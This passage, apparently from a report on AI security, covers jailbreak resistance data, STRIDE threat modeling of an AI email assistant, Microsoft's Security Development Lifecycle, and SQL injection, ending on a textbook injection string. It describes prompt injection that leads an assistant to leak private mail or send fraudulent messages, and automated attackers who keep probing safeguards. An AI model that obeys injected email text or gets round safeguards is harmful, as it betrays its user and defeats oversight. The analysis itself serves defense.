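Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula suggests, because p rises as they go. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can go back and try something else. If the safeguards had an independent 1% chance of failing on each call, the attacker would succeed in 98% of such tests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 in this test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI researchers sending thousands of automated requests to a model that had declined to help, until it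 gave them a dangerous answer.

Account bans limit k. Suppose a lab closes an account after five blocked requests. With p = 1%, each account gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success, so the attacker needs 14 accounts for an even chance. That takes the same total number of attempts as before, but the attacker has to keep getting new accounts and may leave a trail in doing so. A lab with a wide safety margin can't ban people this quickly, because it blocks requests from many legitimate users by design. As a milder measure, OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, which lowers p for the people most likely to keep trying.

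Monitoring can also catch a jailbreak after it has succeeded. This helps least when a single reply contains everything the attacker wanted, because the lab can't take back a dangerous answer. The lab has more time to notice and shut down a cyberattack that needs the model's help over many hours.

### Whether jailbreaks run out

Rescorla asked whether patching uses up a program's flaws, and in OpenBSD their number did fall, though slowly. But OpenBSD's code is finite, and a repaired line usually stays repaired, whereas the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and calculated that these could combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They adapted the techniques instead of copying published prompts because labs patch the exact attacks that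 circulate widely, but the underlying mechanism often still works in a new form. Williams-King and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2025.

A large stock of known jailbreak techniques has stopped working against two labs' models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of these techniques and 500 that experts had put together. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, four involving weapons and the fifth cyberattacks. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks and 385 of the expert ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a universal attack by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The researchers found none against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the previous Claude and GPT models had also held up. However, they did not test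 attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are among the most powerful.

Grok's record looks more like the result of patching one area at a time. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, the time for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The experts broke the first system with a publicly known weakness but had to find a new one for the second. When it reported these results, AISI had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In April 2026 it took about six hours to find one for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest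 models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the jailbreak worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. The earlier tests covered biological misuse, so the similar times don't show that progress had stopped. CNAS, citing Anthropic, reports that AISI needed hours to jailbreak Fable 5 in single exchanges and days to extend the method to longer tasks. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

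*Constitutional Classifiers++* allows a closer comparison because one company tested four successive defenses in much the same way. Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

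| Defense | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

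The cost clearly fell, and the rate of vulnerabilities probably did too, but the counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would reduce that to one or none about 12% of the time. The time needed to find them did not rise steadily either. The single universal jailbreak of the second system took 100 hours to find, while the one vulnerability in the final version took 30. According to a footnote, participants in the paid testing program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

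Those tools are improving. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Fable 5.1's safeguards still performed well in later tests. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, tested the model's cybersecurity safeguards over about 74 hours and 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions it got one with help from a weaker model. In a separate test, the security company Gray Swan got useful information for only two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries.

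Labs can't expect newer models to become harder to jailbreak just because they are more capable. When AISI compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into building and testing its defenses.

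## Threat modeling: listing the ways a system can be attacked before building it

Testers can attack a model only after a lab has built it, but engineers can look for possible attacks while a product is still being designed and is easy to change. They write a threat model, which describes what they want to protect, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. Microsoft has had a documented method for this since 1999. An AI assistant that reads a user's email and can send mail for her is a good test of the method.

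### The STRIDE list

Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, asked Microsoft's product teams to look for six kinds of threat during design. The article appeared in an internal company journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, according to *20 Years of STRIDE*. The initials of the six spell STRIDE:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else. An outsider emails the user under her boss's name, and the assistant believes it.
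- Tampering is changing data without permission. An outsider gets a false statement into the summary the assistant writes for her.
- Repudiation is being able to deny an action. Her account sends an insult, and nobody can tell whether she or the assistant wrote it.
- Information disclosure is showing data to people who shouldn't see it. The assistant forwards her bank statements to a stranger.
- Denial of service is making a system unusable. Someone sends enormous attachments until the assistant stops working.
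- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers one shouldn't have. A stranger who can only send her email gains the use of her assistant, which can read all of it.

Kohnfelder and Garg distinguished a threat, which is something harmful that could happen, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. A team can therefore list threats before it has written any code that might contain a vulnerability. One of their examples of elevation of privilege is a trusted program that runs untrusted data as code, which an unchecked buffer can allow. Prompt injection is similar, so it fits under elevation of privilege in their 1999 list, but only an analyst who realizes that an email can act like code will classify it that way.

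### Drawing the email assistant

In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack describes the method as it stood in 2008, when he ran it. A team draws the system, lists the threats, chooses countermeasures and checks the result. The drawing is a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems the team doesn't control), processes (running code), data stores and data flows. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, which have different privileges on either side. Microsoft chose this diagram type because it is easy to understand and because many attacks travel with the data.

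The email assistant has two external entities, the user and everyone who might write to her. It has two data stores, her mailbox and a log of what the assistant has done. There are also two processes, because the model never touches the mailbox itself. As Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, explain, an ordinary program around the model fetches the emails and carries out the actions the model asks for. Eight flows connect these parts:

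1. Someone sends the user an email, which arrives in her mailbox.
2. The user asks the program for something, such as a summary of the night's mail.
3. The program fetches emails from the mailbox.
4. The program joins them to the developer's instructions and the user's request, and passes everything to the model.
5. The model returns an answer or asks the program to send an email.
6. The program sends the email.
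7. The program shows the user the answer.
8. The program records its actions in the log.

Outside text enters the system through incoming email. An engineer used to ordinary mail software might draw a trust boundary there and treat everything in the mailbox as the user's data, which is reasonable if the software only displays messages. With an AI assistant, the sender's text crosses a more important boundary when the program combines it with the model's instructions, because the model that reads it can also generate requests to send mail. The last boundary is where outgoing mail leaves the system.

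Wu and colleagues assume the attacker knows only the victim's email address. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a set of tests for a simulated email assistant, lets the attacker control an incoming message's sender field, subject and body, but not impersonate the user or alter mail from her real contacts.

### Going through the list

Microsoft's teams used to find threats by brainstorming, which could work for experts. Other engineers were told to "think like an attacker" but didn't know how. Shostack shows security experts the difficulty by asking them to think like a professional chef. Microsoft replaced brainstorming with a rule that lists the threats to each kind of element in a system, which two of its engineers derived from past vulnerabilities. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen) sets out the rule. An external entity can be spoofed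 or can deny its actions (repudiation). Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. A process is open to all five of these threats and to elevation of privilege. Shostack adds repudiation for logs, because an attacker may want to delete them.

For the email assistant this gives

2 entities × 2 + 2 processes × 6 + 8 flows × 3 + 2 stores × 3 + 1 for the log = 47 questions

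Many of the 47 threats are routine, such as a stranger altering the answer on its way to the user's screen, which ordinary encryption prevents. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, lists the large number of threats STRIDE produces among its well-known weaknesses, along with its dependence on a good diagram.

A more important weakness of that list here is that the six categories leave out whether anyone authorized an action. When the assistant forwards the bank statements, the user's own software sends them from her own account with a valid login. An engineer who checks the outgoing flow for stolen passwords and missing encryption will find nothing wrong. The action may also look like one she wants. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) lists replying to an email with whatever information the sender has requested as a normal use of such an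 assistant. A rule against doing what an email asks would stop the attack, but it would also remove this feature.

### Ranking the threats

Microsoft for a time scored threats with a scheme called DREAD. Shostack objected that it added numbers without defining their scales, which made guesswork look like calculation. A common alternative is to multiply a threat's impact by its likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) rejects this for AI products with very many users, because something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day worldwide. It recommends prioritizing threats by impact alone and using likelihood only to shape the response.

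Having many users is a good reason not to dismiss a rare threat, but it doesn't justify leaving likelihood out of the ranking, because more users make every threat more frequent by the same factor and the order stays the same. A better reason to leave it out is that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack that hasn't been invented yet. In Wu and colleagues' controlled tests, existing prompt injections succeeded against email assistants only 5% to 8% of the time, while a new attack designed for such assistants succeeded 74% of the time. A team that had based its ranking on the older attacks would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of at least nine. The researchers also hijacked all 63 real applications they tried, usually within two attempts, and 22 vendors acknowledged the risk.

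Ranked by impact, the main threats to the email assistant might look like this:

| Rank | Threat | STRIDE category | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text in an email makes the assistant send private mail to an attacker | Elevation of privilege, then information disclosure | User approves mail to new addresses |
| 2 | Text in an email makes the assistant send fraudulent messages to the user's contacts | Elevation of privilege, then spoofing | User approves each message |
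| 3 | Text in an email makes the assistant give the user a false summary | Tampering | Summary links to the original emails |
| 4 | The assistant trusts a message with a forged sender name | Spoofing | Program checks the full address |
| 5 | Nobody can tell who caused a message to be sent | Repudiation | Log records what the model had read |
| 6 | Huge attachments exhaust the assistant's computing budget | Denial of service | Limit on size |

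The leak ranks first because the user can't recall a sent email, and because a mailbox often holds password-reset messages for other accounts. Someone who cared most about the user's reputation might rank the fraudulent messages first. Teams have to debate the ranking as part of threat modeling, but the method doesn't determine which ranking is right.

Shostack lists Microsoft's countermeasures in order of preference: redesign the system, use a standard defense, invent a new one with caution, or accept the risk. Asking the user for approval is weaker than a redesign. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) warns that an attacker who can only email a user can extract information from her inbox even if she must approve every draft her AI assistant writes. A redesign would, for instance, remove the assistant's ability to send email when she has only asked for a summary.

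### How well threat modeling finds flaws

Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, reported that Microsoft's central security team considered threat modeling the "highest-priority component" of the SDL. They argued that bug counts understate its value because it mostly prevents bugs, and prevented bugs can't be counted. This is plausible, but it makes the team's judgment hard to test, and they acknowledged that the judgment rested on anecdotal data. When a reviewer asked Shostack for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones, he answered "I make no such claim" and said only that they were useful. Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012) describes about nine months of work with customers, in which every threat model turned up an insecure design. There was evidently plenty to find, but this result doesn't show how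 much the threat models missed.

Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students, working in teams, apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's online system. Two experts decided which threats from Microsoft's published catalog applied, then compared them with each team's report. In the first two years of the study, the average team found 21 valid threats, missed 39 and reported five that were wrong. One team missed only two, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. In the third year, other students analyzed a version of the system with some security built in and missed 69% of the threats. At best, the students found 1.8 valid threats an hour.

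These results are sobering, but they are weak evidence about professionals. The students were new to STRIDE, and the study had no group working without it, so STRIDE may still have helped them. The experts also counted every missed threat equally, whether serious or trivial. Perhaps the most useful finding is that the students did not seem to realize how much they had missed. Switching to another variant of STRIDE may not help much. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared analyzing a diagram element by element with analyzing it interaction by interaction, and found no significant difference in the 45 students' accuracy or speed.

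The best evidence from a workplace concerns a different method. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught 25 people who defend New York City's computers to identify the asset everything else depends on and work out what could disable it. The participants proposed 147 countermeasures, 64% of them new to the organization. Over the next 120 days, the ones the city adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented five hijackings of privileged accounts. The study had no comparison group, so other defenses might have stopped some of these attacks anyway. After 30 days, 20 of the 25 participants were using the method in their daily work without reminders.

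One small test on an AI product had discouraging results. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods, all meant to handle AI, to a real product that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They checked the results against a list of ten major risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organization. Nine of the ten applied to the product. The method based on STRIDE found three of the nine and missed prompt injection, the first on the list. The other two methods found four each, including prompt injection.

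None of the methods found what OWASP calls excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task needs and is the mistake behind the top two threats to the email assistant. None found supply-chain threats either, although the product depended on a model from another company. The study covered only one product, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risks. But the exercise helped the product's developers. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services.

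### Threat models at AI companies

Microsoft has adapted its method for AI since at least 2019, when it published *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) as a supplement to its security design reviews. In February 2026 Microsoft said it was expanding the SDL to cover AI. In guidance from that year, it asks teams to map where untrusted data enters, decide what the system must never do, and plan how to detect and respond to failures. It treats the step that assembles the prompt as a separate security boundary, as in the email assistant's diagram. Teams should also consider harm that doesn't involve an attacker, such as a user trusting a wrong summary. The original description of STRIDE mentioned accidents, but the six categories mostly describe intruders.

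A companion page, Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, tells teams to document the permissions of every tool the model can use. It also describes the drawbacks, which include more complex designs, slower responses and staff time spent on approvals. Neither document gives figures on how many flaws the new method finds.

Google's Secure AI Framework covers much of the same material. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, announced a second version with a map of the risks that agents create across a whole system. The new version has three principles: an agent must have clearly identified human controllers, its powers must be limited, and people must be able to observe its actions and plans. Each of these principles would change the email assistant's diagram. Google also gave the data behind its risk map to an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, so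 that other companies don't have to map the risks from scratch.

All this carries over fairly directly from ordinary software, because a team can finish listing an agent's tools, data stores and permissions. The model is harder, because nobody can list everything it might do and any text that reaches it could be an attack. For the email assistant, a team can avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that an attacker already controls the model and asking what the surrounding program would let the model do. Wu and colleagues similarly note that the permissions a user grants the assistant limit the damage. The team then has to list two powers, reading and sending, instead of an endless number of prompts.

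That list grows quickly as developers add tools. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an older article for programmers, says that securing each part of a system doesn't prove the whole is secure, because threats often appear only when engineers join systems together. For example, an assistant that can read email but not send it can leak what it reads once someone gives it a web browser, because the browser can also send data out.

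Traditional threat modeling already let teams accept some risks. In 1999 Kohnfelder and Garg thought it often reasonable to leave denial-of-service threats unaddressed, and Shostack's list of countermeasures ends with accepting the risk. Microsoft therefore overstates the difference when it says that some remaining risk is normal for AI, whereas traditional threat modeling assumes that teams can remove risks completely. But the risks that teams accept with AI now include the most serious threat on their list.

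Assuming the model is compromised doesn't help with jailbreaks, and STRIDE fits them badly too. A user who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon may have logged in under her own name, altered no data and seen nobody's private files. *TRACE* points out that a threat model works best when its categories match the kind of risk, which is why privacy researchers made their own version of STRIDE.

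AI labs have done something similar for misuse. Their safety frameworks, the policies that state which dangers a company will test for and guard against, start from severe harms such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. The labs then ask who might cause each harm and how much a model would help them. Shostack calls this attacker-centric threat modeling and warns that makers of widely used software struggle to estimate attackers' resources and motives. The dispute over Fable 5 was mainly about a similar estimate, of how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do.

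A lab that starts from harms gets a list short enough to test, but its tests cover only the harms on that list. For example, the eight forbidden questions in Anthropic's classifier tests all concerned weapons, so a model could refuse all eight and still help someone write the fraudulent emails in the second row of the table.

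## Security checks at every stage of development

A threat model only helps if engineers act on it, so Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) gives product teams security work at every stage, from the first plans to repairs after release. Lipner and Howard described the whole process in 2005. For example, a team has a chance at almost every stage to prevent an unchecked buffer, find it or make it less harmful. Code Red got into Microsoft's web servers through this kind of mistake.

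### From the first plans to the final review

When a team starts planning a product, it asks the company's central security team for an adviser, or "security buddy". The adviser reviews the plans, tells the team which security milestones it must meet, and stays with the project until release.

During design, engineers identify the components on which the product's security depends. They set rules for the whole product, such as giving each part only the access its task needs (least privilege). They also list all the places where an attacker can reach the product (the attack surface) and question anything that adds to them. Features that most customers won't use should be off by default, so that an unchecked buffer in one of them endangers fewer people. The team also writes its threat models during design and may set extra conditions for release. For a heavily attacked product, for example,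 it might require a period in which outsiders report no flaw that affects the new version.

Once programmers start writing code, coding standards steer them toward safer ways of handling text and memory, which prevents many unchecked buffers. Static analysis tools then scan the code without running it and flag remaining mistakes. Fuzzing tools run the program with malformed input, such as a field that is far too long, to see whether it fails. Someone has to set up a fuzzing tool for each file format or network protocol, but it often finds errors that static analysis misses. Neither kind of tool finds every mistake, so trained developers also read the code.

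When the features are complete and outside users are trying the product, the team holds a "security push", a period of concentrated code review and testing. Microsoft arrived at this timing by accident, because Windows Server 2003 had already reached that stage when the company halted development in early 2002. It kept the timing because reviewers at that stage see the finished product, including old code carried over unchanged from earlier versions.

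The Final Security Review takes place two to six months before the software is complete, when the team expects to make few changes except security fixes. The central security team conducts it, so the people who built the product don't judge their own work. The product team fills in a questionnaire and sits for an interview. Reviewers then reopen bugs that the team marked as security problems and later dismissed. They also check whether flaws recently reported in similar software affect this product. A major release also gets a penetration test, in which testers try to break in. The review gives managers an idea of how well the product will withstand attack. Lipner and Howard say that it isn't simply pass or fail and can't find every remaining vulnerability.

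After release, Microsoft investigates the flaws that outsiders report. An isolated mistake may need only a patch, but other flaws may lead engineers to improve the scanning tools or review an entire subsystem. In 2001, Microsoft announced two unchecked buffers in Index Server within six weeks, and a thorough investigation of the first might have turned up the second. Lipner (2010), in *The Security Development Lifecycle*, adds that the company traces each flaw to a failure of people, process or automation, and considers the cause when it next revises the SDL. Microsoft revised the SDL every six months at first, and yearly from late 2007.

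### Training and the central security team

By 2005 Microsoft was making the SDL mandatory for software that connects to a network, handles personal data or is meant for use in organizations. Games for very young children, such as its "Magic School Bus" series, were exempt. Howard said about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped had to follow the process, according to *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005).

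Engineers in the affected groups had to take security training every year. Lipner and Howard explain that even graduates who had studied security were more likely to know about cryptography than about buffer overruns. Experienced engineers needed the training too, because attacks change. Internet News' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* reports that more than 15,000 Microsoft developers received SDL-related training in the program's early years. According to Epstein's *Review of the 20th Annual Computer Security Applications Conference* (2004), Lipner told the conference that code seemed to improve after developers took the training, but he had only anecdotal evidence.

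Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small compared with its engineering workforce. The team maintains the SDL, develops the training and supplies the advisers, but product teams have to solve their own security problems. The central team also conducts the final reviews and investigates flaws that outsiders report after release, so it can find out what its reviews missed.

### Microsoft's counts

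Microsoft judged the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) mainly by the flaws that outsiders reported. According to Epstein's notes, Lipner reasoned that the company couldn't control those reports and so couldn't manipulate the numbers. The main comparison is between Windows 2000, which Microsoft developed without the new process, and Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to go through large parts of it.

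In 2004 Microsoft compared the number of security bulletins it had rated critical or important for each product in its first 320 days. Rossi (2004) reported in *Windows Server 2003 security questioned* that Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, did his own count and got a much smaller difference. Lipner and Howard's paper compared the first year, and Naraine gives its totals. The New York Times later published Microsoft's figures for two and a half years, which the blog post *Counting Vulnerabilities* (2005) quotes.

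| Count | Period after release | Windows 2000 | Windows Server 2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2004 | 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Wilcox, 2004 | About 320 days | 28 | 15 | 46% |
| Lipner and Howard, 2005 | One year | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Microsoft, via the New York Times, 2005 | Two and a half years | 69 | 41 | 41% |

Windows Server 2003 had fewer bulletins in every count, but the four counts can't all have used the same definition. If they had, Microsoft would have issued 22 bulletins for Windows 2000 in about six weeks, raising the total from 40 to 62, and then only seven in the following year and a half.

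Critics suspected that Microsoft's rating scale had caused some of the difference. Microsoft explained in *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that its old scale had no "important" level between critical and moderate, so it had re-rated the Windows 2000 bulletins under the newer rules. This could explain why Microsoft counted more bulletins for Windows 2000 than Wilcox did, but not why it counted fewer for Windows Server 2003, which it had rated under the newer rules from the start. Wilcox may have included less serious bulletins, and he seems to have counted for a few weeks longer.

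A bulletin can also cover many flaws. *Microsoft Releases Patches for a Raft of Critical Vulnerabilities* (Bekker, 2004) describes one from April 2004 that fixed 14. Microsoft had switched to monthly patch releases the previous October, about six months after Windows Server 2003 came out. A monthly schedule makes it easier to combine fixes, so the number of bulletins could have dropped even if the number of flaws had not. Three of the 14 flaws were critical for Windows Server 2003 and five for Windows 2000, but the much older Windows NT 4.0 also had only three critical flaws.

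In a later interview published by Microsoft (2005), Howard said that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important *vulnerabilities* than Windows 2000 in its first year. If he used his terms strictly, this figure avoids the problem above.

Microsoft's SQL Server and Exchange teams also each held a security push before releasing a service pack, a large collection of fixes. Microsoft issued 13 bulletins for SQL Server 2000 in the 15 months before its service pack and three in the 15 months after. For Exchange 2000, it issued seven in the 21 months before and one in the 21 months after. If the pushes had made no difference and bulletins arrived at random, a split at least this favorable would happen about 1% of the time for SQL Server and about 3.5% of the time for Exchange.

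Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the decline, but the software's age might partly explain it. Reports of old flaws in OpenBSD also fell by about half over several years, without any comparable change in how its developers worked. SQL Server's decline was much steeper and faster, so age probably isn't the only cause.

Microsoft's web server, IIS 6, had the most striking record. The Code Red and Nimda worms had made its predecessor notorious. Microsoft issued no security bulletins for IIS 6 in nearly a year after its release, and only one in the first two years, for a component that customers had to install separately.

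Lipner and Howard called it "premature" to make conclusive claims from such small samples. Windows Server 2003 came out before Microsoft formally adopted the SDL, and the first products to go through the entire process did not appear until November 2005. The early figures are therefore evidence for the security push, the new default settings and the final review, which Microsoft introduced at nearly the same time. Nobody built a similar product without them for comparison, so the counts can't separate their effects. Lipner thought a company short of money should start with threat modeling and static analysis.

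### Evidence from outside Microsoft

The US National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated Windows 7 for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. Route Fifty quotes the agency's finding that the number of flaws recorded for Microsoft products in a national database had declined since the company adopted the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). But the NSA wasn't a detached judge, because it had shared its expertise with Microsoft to strengthen that version of Windows, according to ITPro's *US National Security Agency ‘enhanced’ Windows 7*.

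Some specialists doubted that public counts could settle the question. Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics* (2008) covers a dispute that began when the analyst Pete Lindstrom offered other reasons why people might be reporting fewer flaws. A researcher who sells a flaw privately, for instance, doesn't add to the public total. According to Dark Reading's *Financial Services Industry Employs Microsoft SDL In New Secure Software Model*, Lipner later said Microsoft would also track how easily attackers could exploit its flaws, which he considered a better measure of the SDL.

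The kinds of flaw matter too. In a 2011 mailing-list discussion, one participant complained that the types of vulnerability in Microsoft's products had hardly changed over the years. Christey (2011) replied that the change was hard to see because the company's advisories used vague terms such as "memory corruption". He wrote that many of the newer flaws were of kinds that few people could yet detect or reliably exploit. If he was right, mistakes that are easier to find had become rarer, which is what static analysis and training should achieve.

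USENIX's *Musings* (2020) judges the 2002 halt in development more harshly: "It didn't work." The editorial concedes that worms became less rampant but notes that administrators still had to install patches frequently. That is a fair complaint about the burden on customers, but it is too strict a test of the SDL, since Lipner and Howard expected that software would always ship with some vulnerabilities.

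Larger studies have not found a clear benefit from security practices in general. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) examined open-source packages, which are free components that programmers build into their software. An automated tool called Scorecard had rated each package on practices such as code review. These ratings explained only 9% to 12% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities that outsiders reported, and packages with better overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

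Popular packages probably attract both careful maintainers and more people looking for vulnerabilities, and a project may adopt better practices because someone has found flaws in it. The study therefore doesn't show that good practices cause flaws. Scorecard also measures some practices crudely. It gives credit for a security policy if it finds a file with the right name, and for fuzzing if the project appears on a particular list. These checks are far less thorough than an independent team reviewing a product for months, so the study is stronger evidence about the limits of checklists than about the SDL.

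A panel at the 2004 conference had made a similar point. Someone asked whether there was scientific evidence that any development process helps with security, and the answer was no. One panelist, discussing a scheme that rates how consistently an organization follows its own procedures, observed that a company could earn the top rating by consistently never checking for buffer overflows.

### What a productive final test means

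Lipner and Howard report that "penetration testing is not the way to achieve security", a finding they thought would surprise no experienced security researcher. They considered threat modeling, code review, automated tools and fuzzing much more thorough. Microsoft used the penetration test in the final review to judge whether a product was ready, rather than relying on it to find bugs. If testers found many bugs, the earlier stages had failed, and the team was supposed to redo that work as well as fix those bugs.

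Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose that testers find a fraction f of a product's vulnerabilities, and that they find n of them. Once the team has fixed those,

vulnerabilities remaining = n × (1 − f) / f

If testers find one in five vulnerabilities, a team that finds and fixes ten still ships the product with 40, while a team that finds and fixes one ships with four. Nobody knows in practice what fraction testers find, but for the same amount of testing, a longer list of findings usually means that more vulnerabilities remain.

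### Testing a model before release

AI labs rely heavily on red teaming, which means attacking their own systems, or hiring others to attack them, to find weaknesses. Fable 5 went through thousands of hours of red teaming, yet Amazon's researchers got past its safeguards within days. Government institutes also test some models. In 2024, the British and American institutes examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. Red teaming is the closest equivalent to a penetration test, so by Microsoft's standard the labs depend too much on the wrong stage.

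Labs can reasonably reply that a model has no source code to review. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can read them to find the one that lets a jailbreak succeed. Code review and static analysis therefore have no direct equivalent for the model itself, but fuzzing does, because it needs only inputs and a way to detect failure. Labs already use automated attackers in a similar way. A fuzzing tool can often detect failure by a crash, but a lab needs a person or another model to judge whether an answer is harmful.

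The reply applies to less of an AI product than it seems to. For example, the program around an email assistant's model is ordinary code that engineers can review. Reviewing it helps against prompt injection, but much less against jailbreaks.

Labs can also check a model's training data for tampering. In its February 2026 account of the SDL for AI, Microsoft says that training data and model weights, the numbers that training produces, need as much protection as source code. It gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who corrupts a login system's training data so that a picture of a raccoon with a monocle unlocks any account. NIST's SP 800-218A, a 2024 supplement to its secure software development guidelines, also recommends that AI developers check the integrity of training data before using it. These checks can catch tampering, but clean data doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse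 a cleverly worded harmful request.

Even if securing a model depends more on testing, labs can still follow Microsoft's advice about what to do with the results. Anthropic followed it when it redesigned its classifiers to read requests and answers together. xAI seems to have fixed Grok more narrowly, since the model became harder to jailbreak in only one of the five areas outside experts tested.

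AI labs would also benefit from the final review's check for flaws already found in similar products, because jailbreaks often work on more than one company's models. The random search that Timm and colleagues ran against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost so little that a lab could repeat it before every release.

In some respects the labs' reviews go further than Microsoft's did. The Final Security Review informed the product team and the company's top managers, whereas AI labs publish many of their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Their safety frameworks resemble the release conditions Microsoft's teams set during design. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required sufficient safeguards before the company could release a model with a high level of dangerous capability. An internal advisory group reviewed the evidence, and the company's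 leaders decided. As with the process ratings the 2004 panel discussed, a lab can follow such a framework faithfully and still miss a danger that its tests don't cover.

### Reviews when models come out every two weeks

Microsoft planned its final review around a slow release schedule. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Google may have tested each model for more than two weeks, since a company can prepare several in parallel. But if it had kept each model stable for even two months before release, it would have frozen all four before the first came out, and it couldn't have used what it learned from attacks on the first to change the other three.

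Software companies met this problem when they moved to online services. By 2010 Microsoft had a version of the SDL for projects without an end date. Teams repeated the most critical tasks in every short cycle of work, did some only once, and spread the rest over several cycles. In a later description of its "continuous SDL", Microsoft says it ships some services several times a day and automates security measurements where it can. In trials of CodeQL, a static analysis tool, teams resolved 92% of the resulting tasks on time. This shows that engineers acted on the warnings, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities they prevented. Microsoft also expects that some checks may never be fully automatic.

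The SDL for AI extends this approach. Microsoft acknowledges that new models and tools arrive too quickly for traditional reviews, leaving less time for testing, so it proposes repeated checks and closer monitoring after release. Besides threat modeling, the new guidance covers monitoring AI systems, protecting their memory, controlling what agents can access, publishing models and shutting systems down safely. Microsoft's announcement gives no results comparable to the bulletin counts of 2004 and 2005.

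A lab can speed up much of the testing. Software can rerun old jailbreaks on each new model, and the outside test of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards took about 74 hours. Acting on bad results takes longer. In two weeks, a lab may manage to retrain a classifier to block the attacks testers found, but it will rarely have time to change how it trains the model or redesign the product that uses it. A rapid release schedule therefore pushes labs back toward patching, even when tests show that the problem comes from the model's training or the product's design.

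## Removing a whole class of flaw at its source

Code review, fuzzing and penetration testing look for mistakes that programmers have already made. The software industry made some of its largest gains with tools that prevent such mistakes. A tool of this kind can remove a whole class of flaw, meaning all the vulnerabilities that share one root cause. SQL injection became rare this way, and memory errors such as unchecked buffers are becoming rarer in products whose makers have switched programming languages.

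### SQL injection and the parameterized query

Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and looks up the balance, much as in an example from OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. The obvious way to write the program is to join whatever the customer types into the command. If she types `tom`, the database receives

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'`

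and returns Tom's balance. But if someone types `tom' or '1'='1`, the database receives

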